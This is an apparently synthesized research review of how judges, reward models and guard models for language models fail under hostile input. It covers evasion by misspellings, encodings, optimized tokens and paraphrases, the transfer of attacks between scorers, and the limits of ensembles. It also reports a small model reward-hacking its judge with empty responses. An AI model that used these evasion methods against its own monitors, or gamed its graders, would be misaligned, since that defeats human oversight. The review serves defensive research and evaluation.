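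Li and colleagues argue that a language model could plausibly write the strings from *AdvJudge-Zero*, because each token is a likely continuation of the text before it. But when they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters against Omni-Judge, it never discovered the formatting markers that fool this judge, and training did not collapse. A high false-pass rate on a list of strings therefore doesn't show how often a generator will write one.

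With no attacker involved, the same small model found a simpler way to exploit the Qwen3 judge. It accumulated at least 200 false passes in 5 of 10 training runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K, and 88% of the false passes across all 20 runs were empty responses. When the researchers used a version of the judge retrained on their strings, no run reached 200 false passes. A stronger 7-billion-parameter model relied less on the exploit because it solved more of the problems.

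In one run, the model wrote about 2,400 coherent solutions before its responses began to shrink, eventually becoming empty. If a generator with fixed weights returned an empty response once in 2,400 attempts, best-of-30 would encounter one on about 1.2% of prompts, and a minimum length would exclude it. Generic openings are much more common, because many normal solutions start with one. They become a problem if the system cuts the response off early, or if it uses a judge meant for complete answers to score a prefix and stops at the first passing score.

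Judges can also overrate unfinished responses. Li and colleagues trained the small model against General-Verifier, a judge that writes out its reasoning before deciding. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge sometimes supplied the answer itself and then marked the solution correct. All five training runs collapsed, and about half of the responses in each were false passes. This error can occur without an attacker or unusual text, because any system that limits response length will produce some unfinished solutions.

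Fluent wrong answers are the most common overrated responses, since generators write them whenever a problem is too hard. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to a set of 500 MATH problems, with no attack involved. Step-by-step search with a process reward model makes the problem worse. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows theoretically that partial solutions with no route to a correct answer become more likely to receive a spuriously high score as the reasoning gets longer. The search then expands these and drops sound alternatives. The paper's remedy ranks partial solutions by how well they would do under the worst plausible errors in the scores, so a single extreme score counts for less. Without retraining any model, it improved the results of ordinary guided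 search by 17% to 35% on average.

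## How reliable are guard models on hostile input?

Guard models catch most plainly harmful requests, but small changes to the text can get many of the same requests past them. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested 15 models on 100 plainly harmful requests, and the models failed to flag an average of 7%. One typo in each keyword raised the average to 17%. A single extra token, chosen by an optimizer, raised it to 45%.

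### Why a guard misreads text that the generator understands

Some guard model errors begin with tokenization. A misspelled or oddly spaced word splits into different tokens from the normal word, and models with different vocabularies may split it differently. A model can interpret an unusual split only if it learned in training what the fragments mean. Generators have usually been trained on far more text containing typos, slang and codes than guard models have, so they are more likely to recover the meaning.

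Guards also tend to have less capacity and narrower training than the models they protect. A researcher interviewed in Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails* describes most of them as light classifiers fine-tuned on curated data. The gap can be large on encoded text. Bassani and Sanchez encoded their harmful requests, along with 100 harmless ones, in several ways that many large models can decode. Granite Guardian 3 8B, a guard from IBM, passed every request, harmful or harmless, under one encoding and blocked every request under another.

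A guard may also have a shorter context window (the most text a model can read at once) than the generator. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that add retrieved documents to the user's request. It excluded the older Llama Guard 2 from tests with eight or more documents because most of the inputs were too long for it. If a system cuts long inputs to fit its guard, the generator may act on text that the guard never received.

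Even when everything fits in the context window, the guard reads its policy, the conversation and any documents as one sequence of tokens. This format doesn't force it to treat the policy as instructions and the rest as material to classify. She et al. showed that even harmless text can cause errors. Adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests changed the verdicts of five guards in 3% to 24% of cases, or 10.9% on average. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

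For harmless requests, most of the verdict changes were corrections. The passages seem to have pushed verdicts toward "safe" regardless of the request. Instructing the guards to ignore retrieved documents made verdicts more stable in three of the five models, but it increased the proportion of changes that were errors in four of the five.

A guard can also answer a request like an ordinary chatbot instead of classifying it. Young (2025) tested ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found that two of them sometimes did this, in 13.6% of one guard's outputs and 11.1% of the other's.

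The last cause is training on known attacks, which can teach a guard to recognize an attack's wording instead of the harm in the request. Bassani and Sanchez tested this with a published template that wraps a request in a fictional scene. Each of the four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of the harmful requests in this template, but they also blocked most of the harmless ones. When the researchers reworded the template but kept its logic, the same models missed between 29% and 98% of the harmful requests, counting a request as missed if any of five versions got through.

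### Natural changes and optimized attacks

The table shows more of Bassani and Sanchez's results, with separate columns for Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard in the study, and for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. The false-block columns cover harmless requests changed in the same ways. The rows for misspelled and disguised keywords average several variants. A dash means the researchers did not try the change on harmless requests.

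| Change to the request | False passes, average of 15 models | Llama Guard 3 8B, false passes | Llama Guard 3 8B, false blocks | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, false passes | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Misspelled keywords | 17% | 9% | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Disguised keywords | 18% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| Indirect wording | 30% | 32% | – | 6% | – |
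| One optimized token | 45% | 54% | – | 13% | – |
| Four optimized tokens | 96% | 100% | – | 98% | – |

The natural changes take no technical skill, and ordinary users make typos by accident. An attacker who can retry succeeds more often. If the attacker uses the most effective variant of each request, the average false-pass rate rises from 17% to 31% for misspellings and from 18% to 42% for disguised keywords. Retrying also helps with published attack templates. When 100 harmful requests were placed in 84 such templates, Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting prompts, but every request got through in at least one template.

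Granite Guardian has low false-pass rates partly because it treats odd spelling as a sign of harm, which is why it also blocks 36% of harmless requests with disguised keywords. This can't explain its whole advantage over Llama Guard, because it also missed far fewer harmful requests that used indirect wording, which contains no odd spelling.

The optimized tokens are a different kind of threat. The researchers found them using each guard's gradients, which requires access to its weights. The 96% figure means that nearly every harmful request has a slightly altered version that the guard misjudges, but it doesn't measure how often someone without the weights would find one. The added tokens also reach the generator, which may still refuse the request. Bassani and Sanchez think one string could plausibly defeat both models, but they didn't test this.

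The paper's tests used unusually blatant harmful requests, all in English, and guards with at most about 9 billion parameters. The paper warns that a low false-pass rate on such requests doesn't show that a guard is robust in general.

### A large drop on new prompts

Young compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 points.

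Accuracy is misleading here because the two sets have different proportions of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that had learned nothing about either set and passed every prompt would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points.

The last two columns of the table correct for this by estimating the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The estimates assume that each guard handled the ten harmless new prompts as well as harmless prompts overall. If that is wrong, the estimates for new prompts could be off by at most about 7 percentage points.

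| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

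Llama Guard's 26-point drop in accuracy almost disappears after adjusting for the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets. It let most prompts through in both, which lowered its accuracy more in the set with fewer harmless prompts. The drops for the three leading guards are real, and Qwen3Guard's is slightly larger than its drop in accuracy. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B has a small gap, but this is little reason to recommend it, because it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and even random guessing would produce no gap.

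Young suggests that contamination may explain the drops. The guards may have seen the public prompts, some of which had circulated since 2022, during training. But Young says that the study cannot prove this, and that the guards may instead have overfitted to a style of prompt or failed on an unfamiliar one.

The new prompts also ask for different things. The public ones often request something openly harmful, while Young's examples of the new ones include a request for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about how a company detects tampering with its machinery. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard that passes such a prompt may be applying its own policy correctly. The 30% for Qwen3Guard therefore probably understates the guard's performance, though it is hard to say by how much.

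### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

A test is easier to interpret if the researcher controls the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of hostile and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total. Each dataset in turn was left out of training and used as the test set, whereas the usual test holds back some prompts from every dataset.

Fomin measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hostile prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when whole datasets were missing, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

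The likely reason is that each dataset has a recognizable format. Six of the datasets contain only hostile prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe that recognizes a prompt's source can label it correctly without detecting hostility. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 89% accuracy from the activations and 97% from sparse autoencoder features. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *False Sense of Security*, also found in controlled experiments that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

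Results on one dataset left out of training did little to predict results on another. On a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9%, while a probe on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model caught none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, and none closed the gap.

The prompts in Fomin's held-out dataset were not written to defeat these probes, so an attacker who knew about the probes could presumably reduce their accuracy further.

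### Verdicts that change with a paraphrase

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether guard models change their verdict when a response is reworded without changing its meaning. Six guards scored responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the cut-off at 0.5. A language model then paraphrased each response, and the researchers counted how often at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict.

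This happened less than 1% of the time for responses that a guard had confidently rated safe (a score of at least 0.75), but 36% to 75% of the time, depending on the guard, for those it had confidently rated unsafe (0.25 or lower). Confident "unsafe" verdicts were much less stable than confident "safe" ones, which suits someone trying to get harmful text through.

Some of these changes may be legitimate, because the 4-billion-parameter model that wrote the paraphrases also checked that they kept the meaning, and it could have softened some unsafe responses. Rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that the unsafe group was small. Simple refusals provide stronger evidence. One guard gave a refusal a score of 0.98, which is clearly safe, but gave another with the same meaning only 0.41, which is unsafe.

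Style alone can also cause errors. Rewriting responses as legal prose, Shakespearean English, melodrama or pirate talk changed the verdict for 6.5% of those that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently rated safe, and the equivalent figure for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B was 18.9%. With ordinary paraphrases, both rates were below 0.3%.

Paraphrase errors matter for any system that keeps sampling until a response passes its guard. Samples for the same prompt are often near-paraphrases of each other, so a guard that rejects one harmful answer may accept the next because it is worded differently. The guard's confidence is a poor indicator of these errors. Pinneri and Louizos found that retraining guards to score paraphrases alike made their verdicts more stable and reduced calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and actual accuracy, by up to 40%.

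### What a threshold can fix

Fomin reports results for the Llama probe at two thresholds and for two guards from Meta. The table uses Fomin's measured rates to estimate the errors each setting would produce for a service that receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attempts to bypass its safeguards and the rest are harmless.

| Guard | Attacks blocked | False passes | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
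|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 712 | 288 | 6,732 | 10% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 595 | 405 | 3,663 | 14% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 485 | 515 | 396 | 55% |
| LlamaGuard | 289 | 711 | 2,970 | 9% |

Raising the probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids 3,069 false blocks but lets 117 more attacks through, or about 26 false blocks avoided for each extra attack missed. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 26 times as much harm as a false block. Even at 0.9, about six in seven blocked prompts are harmless, because harmless prompts are 99 times as common as attacks.

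The best choice also depends on the type of hostile input. LlamaGuard does badly in this table, but it caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, compared with 69.7% for the probe at a threshold of 0.5.

A model judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but changing its instructions has a similar effect. Fomin gave a Llama judge four versions of its instructions and tested it on attacks hidden in outside documents. The most lenient version caught 11% of the attacks and blocked 1.4% of harmless prompts. The strictest caught 93% of the attacks and blocked 18.9% of harmless prompts.

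A threshold helps only if hostile inputs tend to score higher than harmless ones. In a test of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a guard that classifies prompts by their embeddings, a threshold of 0.25 caught all 60 prompts from one family of attacks and none of the 60 from another. The guard assigned most of the missed prompts a probability of harm of about 0.02. A threshold low enough to catch them would probably flag many harmless prompts too.

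### Why published success rates are uncertain

Bassani and Sanchez could count errors directly because they knew which requests were harmful. Studies that attack a whole system usually rely on a model judge instead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human raters. The researchers used 100 harmful requests and five attack methods against four generators, and kept the responses that an automatic judge marked as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of those responses and found only 22% harmful.

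On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The test was unusually hard because it included only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which most judges classify correctly. The judges' accuracy on all responses would be much higher. But an attack's success rate counts the responses that a judge marks as harmful, so errors among those responses inflate it.

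The paper corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. If a judge reports success on 80 of 100 requests and its precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. It samples up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

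Collecting several "harmful" verdicts for each request makes the count more reliable. If each verdict has an independent 25% chance of being right, there is a 76% chance that at least one of five flagged responses is really harmful. Errors on the same request are probably related, so the true chance would be lower.

The corrected rates could still be too low. Nobody rated the responses that the first judge marked as safe, so the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed.

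Differing definitions of a successful attack add to the uncertainty. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce some published success rates in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They point out that one study may count any response that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, another may require a real attempt to answer, and a third may require that the response achieve the harmful aim. Some of the attacks are also several years old, and newer generators may resist them better.

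Their own benchmark uses a panel of judges that they calibrated against human labels. Even so, model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, and they dropped one of their twelve attacks from the results because the panel couldn't grade it properly. When nine people rated the same 40 responses, they agreed more than expected on the final verdict, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.63 on how much practical help a response gave and 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behavior as acceptable.

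Maple and colleagues tested eight generators, and their judges rated the responses unsafe for 11.1% of plain harmful requests and 18.7% of the same requests under attack. If the judges overcount equally in both conditions, most of the error cancels out of the 7.6-point difference. But attacks change the style of the responses, so the errors may not be equal. Three of the generators appeared safer under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that judge errors may be one reason. Another possible reason is that these generators recognize the form of a known attack and refuse it whatever it asks for, much as Granite Guardian blocked harmless requests in a familiar template.

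## Does an input that fools one scorer fool others?

In published tests, inputs developed to attack one model succeed against another at rates from under 1% to almost 90%. The rate depends largely on what the two models have in common and how closely the attack fits the model it was built for.

### Measuring transfer

The source is the model the attacker uses to develop an input, and the target is the model that later receives it. The transfer rate is the share of these inputs that fool the target. This rate can be much higher from model A to model B than from B to A.

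The transfer rate also depends on which errors count. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) counts only inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a guard already misjudges 100 of 1,000 inputs, and a transferred attack makes it misjudge 45 of the other 900. The transfer rate is then 5%. Counting every error after the attack would give 14.5%, but 100 of those 145 errors were present before it.

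Large changes to the input can also inflate the transfer rate, because they damage the input for any model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. The best attack transferred 71.9% of the time on average under the limit on pixel changes that such studies often use, and 14.3% of the time under a limit a quarter as large.

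They also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. A transfer rate of 10% is low if direct attacks succeed 95% of the time, but high if they succeed only 12% of the time.

### Inputs that work on only one model

The lowest transfer rates come from attacks that closely fit one model's details. Shi and colleagues made imperceptible changes to harmless images so that guard models would block them. They built images against each of four guards and tested them on all four. The images caused false blocks 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard they targeted, but only 0.7% to 3.7% on the others. Unaltered images caused false blocks at most 0.4% of the time, only slightly below the lowest transfer rate.

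Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different vision encoders, which convert images into numbers that the rest of the model can process. The attack changes pixels until these numbers resemble those of unsafe images, and another encoder may convert the same pixels into numbers that resemble those of harmless ones. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it separately from the guards' other differences in language model, training data and safety policy. A proper test would compare guards that differ only in their encoders.

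The altered images did work with many user requests that the attack had not used during optimization, so an input can generalize well across prompts and still fail on other models. Low transfer suits the attacker Shi and colleagues describe, a competitor that wants to disrupt a rival's service without triggering false blocks in its own.

Al Masoud and colleagues review a study in which text optimized with one judge's gradients did not fool other judges.

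### Weaknesses that many models share

By contrast, the near-empty answers that Zhao and colleagues tested fooled judges from several companies without being optimized against any particular judge's weights. An attack that exploits a common weakness, such as accepting an answer because it opens like a solution, doesn't depend on the details of one model.

Text optimized against one scorer can also fool others that share its weaknesses. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short passages that make a guard model block harmless requests. Passages found using Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block harmless requests 65.8% of the time and the first Llama Guard 27.8% of the time. They also made two general-purpose models, Vicuna and GPT-4o, refuse such requests 54.8% and 0.7% of the time, respectively.

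The search starts from an openly unsafe prompt and edits it until it looks harmless. Fragments of alarming words may survive and affect other models too, which could explain why the passages transferred much better than Shi and colleagues' images. Similarity between guard models is probably only part of the reason, because Vicuna, which is not a guard model, was fooled about twice as often as the first Llama Guard.

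Al Masoud and colleagues report even higher transfer for an attack on model judges. Text optimized on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. Attacks may also transfer between different types of scorer. Strings that Li and colleagues found using a 3-billion-parameter yes-or-no judge more than doubled the rate at which a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave bad responses high scores.

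Images altered to fool one scorer sometimes fool others. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, optimized images to make a judge answer yes to simple questions about their content. The images also raised scores from larger models in the same family, proprietary judges and specialized evaluators. The attack may have transferred because many ways of grading an image amount to answering such questions.

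### What two models need to have in common

The best-controlled experiments on the causes of transfer use image models, so they are evidence about text scorers only by analogy. An attacker can adjust every pixel slightly but has to replace text a whole token or character at a time, so image attacks can fit one model more closely. Many text scorers also start from the same few public language models, which could make transfer between them more likely.

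**A shared pretrained model.** Developers often adapt a public pretrained network, or backbone, to their own task. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 backbones and tested about 20,000 pairs, using one model to build an attack on the other. They also tried an attack that used only the backbone, without any information about the target's task or training. It changed each image so that the backbone represented it as differently as possible from the original. This attack was nearly as successful as attacks with full access to the target, and more successful than almost all attacks built on another adapted model.

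In another test, one attacker had a source model trained just like the target except for the batch size, the number of examples processed at a time. A second attacker had only the backbone and did at least as well on average. Since both had the backbone, the test shows that the other training details added little. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beat one that queried the target, but they allowed the querying attack only 10 queries per image.

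Attacks built using other adapted models were much weaker when the target's developer had retrained all the weights instead of only the final layers. Among text scorers, a probe on a public generator is most like the more vulnerable design, in which only the final layers are retrained, because anyone can download the generator's weights. A reward model or guard whose developer retrained the whole network may be less vulnerable.

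**Shared design, pretraining and data.** Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors to classify images as real or manipulated, using combinations of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. The attacker tried to make manipulated images pass as real. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each feature added to the transfer rate when the other features were held fixed. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, and CW-EOT looks for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise.

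| Feature shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad type of network, but not the exact design | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Every shared feature increased transfer, but how the features ranked by effect depended on the attack. A developer therefore can't tell from a scorer's design alone how isolated it is from attacks on other scorers. Using a different design does little against an attack that exploits what both models learned from the same data. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

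Developers can make a model harder to fool by training it on attacked inputs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this can also make different models' remaining weaknesses more alike. The researchers attacked a system that answers questions about images, swapping only its vision encoder between tests. Direct attacks succeeded 35% of the time with an ordinary encoder and about 13% of the time with each of three robust ones.

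Images built to fool the ordinary encoder almost never fooled the robust ones, with transfer rates of 0% to 0.6%. Among the robust encoders, the rates were 6% to 12%, or 43% to 91% of the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. Robustness training made successful attacks much harder to find, but an attack that beat one robust encoder often beat the others. All four encoders had the same design, so design alone can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that robust models remain sensitive to the same meaningful parts of an image, while ordinary models react to scattered pixels that vary from one model to another.

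Transfer was much higher among purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier reads it. Images optimized through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against eight others and an undefended classifier. The attacker had the classifier and lacked only the purifier, so a fully private system would be harder to attack. Success also depended on which purifier was used to optimize the images. Against one strong purifier, the rate was 63.6% with the best source but only 7.4% with a simple averaging filter.

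If text scorers behave the same way, developers who all train against the same published attacks could end up with scorers that fail together.

### Language models often make the same mistakes

There is more direct evidence that language models share errors on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42.3% on the other. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% and 12.7% of the time.

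This baseline probably makes the overlap look too large, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any reader. But on the larger leaderboard, the overlap was also 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

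When a judge makes the same error as the model it is scoring, it marks the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often by more when the model came from the same company as the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust agreement for the models' accuracy:

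similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose both are right on 80% of questions with five options. They would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1% of the time, so expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

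Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. In a separate test with nine judges, each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models that resemble a judge also tend to be more accurate, which accounts for part of this correlation. After controlling for accuracy, the judges' correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

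These results suggest choosing a second scorer from another model family, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, find that this helps less than expected. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

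p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested one type of probe on 15 models and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, two models would both accept 9.8% of them at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The measured rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

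Probes shared fewer false acceptances than the models' written verdicts did, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent. A more accurate second scorer may therefore help more than one from a different family.

The results show that scorers from different companies share many errors that an attacker could find without any optimization and that averaging their scores would not remove. They don't measure whether attacks transfer between scorers, because nobody wrote these questions and claims to fool a particular model.

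### Low transfer does not make a scorer safe

A low transfer rate protects a scorer if the attacker must pick a source model blindly and gets only one attempt. In Mamede and colleagues' experiment, the average transfer rate was 7.2% with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. But when they tried the versions of each image made against all 59 other detectors with both attacks, at least one version fooled the target detector for 96.4% of the manipulated images on average.

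Some of those sources were closely related to the target, so the researchers excluded every source that had the target's exact design or had been trained on all of its data. At least one version still fooled the target for 64.5% of images. Many of the remaining sources had the same kind of pretraining as the target, so this test didn't remove every important similarity.

These are upper limits, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which version will work. An attacker with access to the target can instead submit the versions one at a time until one passes, which takes at most 118 attempts per image and requires seeing only the label the target returns. A service could make this harder by limiting queries or detecting repeated submissions of nearly the same image.

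The same approach would work for the false-block attack. At a transfer rate of 3.7%, an attacker who uploads 1,000 altered images to a service will find about 37 that it blocks, and can then distribute only those. The word-swap attack on a reward model showed that an attacker who can query a scorer freely may not need a source model.

Transfer rates also do not measure attacks on several scorers at once. Shi and colleagues optimized each image against a single guard, and Wang and colleagues excluded attacks that combine several sources, so their results show only how often an input built for one model also fools another. An attacker with access to both models can search for an input that fools both, and could succeed much more often. If the system blocks anything that either guard flags, an attacker who wants false blocks needs to fool only one of them, so low transfer between the guards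 offers no protection.

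## When do several scorers make fewer exploitable errors than one?

Instead of relying on one scorer, a system can score each response with several models, called an ensemble, and combine the results. If one model scores a bad response too highly, the others' lower scores should offset the error. This works for mistakes the models make separately but not for mistakes they all make, and language models from different companies share many mistakes even on ordinary questions.

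### How much error averaging removes

Take J scorers, each of which returns the true quality of a response plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error follows in three steps:

1. The average error is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by J².
2. The variance of the sum consists of J individual variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of scorers.
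3. Dividing by J² gives the result:

variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With independent errors, the variance is σ²/J. With correlated errors, it is the same as for a smaller number of independent scorers:

effective number of scorers = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four scorers with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. As the number of scorers J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no ensemble can be equivalent to more than two independent scorers.

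| Correlation ρ | 2 scorers | 4 scorers | 9 scorers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine model judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6, and five judges already reached 1.96. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

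The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. This comparison favors the single judge, because identifying the best one requires labeled data. Still, it shows that weaker judges with similar errors can outvote a good one.

Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, although people often disagreed about these items and some of the judges' "errors" are defensible readings. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.7, and on a set of response comparisons with clear answers it was 2.0. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. Picking judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three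 most similar pairs combined judges from different companies.

### What averaging does to the search bound

For one scorer with normally distributed errors, the largest of K errors is on average at most σ√(2 log K). Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply the same argument to the average error of an ensemble. The standard deviation of the average error replaces σ, and the bound becomes:

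σ√(2 log K / effective number of scorers)

With four scorers that have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 21% lower than with one. If the four choose among 256 candidates, their bound is the same as for one scorer choosing among 32. An unlimited number of scorers with the same correlation would only lower it to the bound for one scorer choosing among 16. An ensemble therefore lets a system consider more candidates before overrating reaches a given level, but overrating can still grow as the number of candidates increases.

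The bound limits how much the ensemble overrates the winner. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, on average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. An error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally doesn't affect this second result, because it can't change which response wins.

Both results rely on the same assumptions as the single-scorer bound. When a search reacts to earlier scores, they apply only if the next candidate's error still averages zero, with the same spread, whatever the search has found so far. An attacker who edits a text step by step toward higher scores breaks this condition. The attacker can also search for text on which the ensemble members err together, so the effective number of members measured on ordinary text may be too high for text under attack.

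### Why disagreement does not reveal shared errors

Designers often treat disagreement between scorers as a warning sign. Suppose they measure it as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If no member is consistently more generous than the others, the expected disagreement is:

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Adding this to the variance of the average error gives σ², the error variance of each scorer. Averaging therefore removes the part of that variance that shows up as disagreement and leaves the part that causes no disagreement. For four scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes 37.5% of the variance and leaves 62.5%.

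Disagreement among scorers measures the errors that averaging already reduces. If four scorers return 5, 3, 1 and −1 for a response with a true quality of 2, they disagree widely, but their average is exactly right. Disagreement does not reveal an error that all the scorers share, such as when all four return 3 for a worthless response.

No statistic computed from the scores alone can detect an error that all the scorers share. When all four scorers return 3, the response may have a quality of 3 and no scoring error, or a quality of 0 with every score 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result, which holds because adding any quantity to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or an exact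 check of the answer, or an assumption about how the scorers' errors arise.

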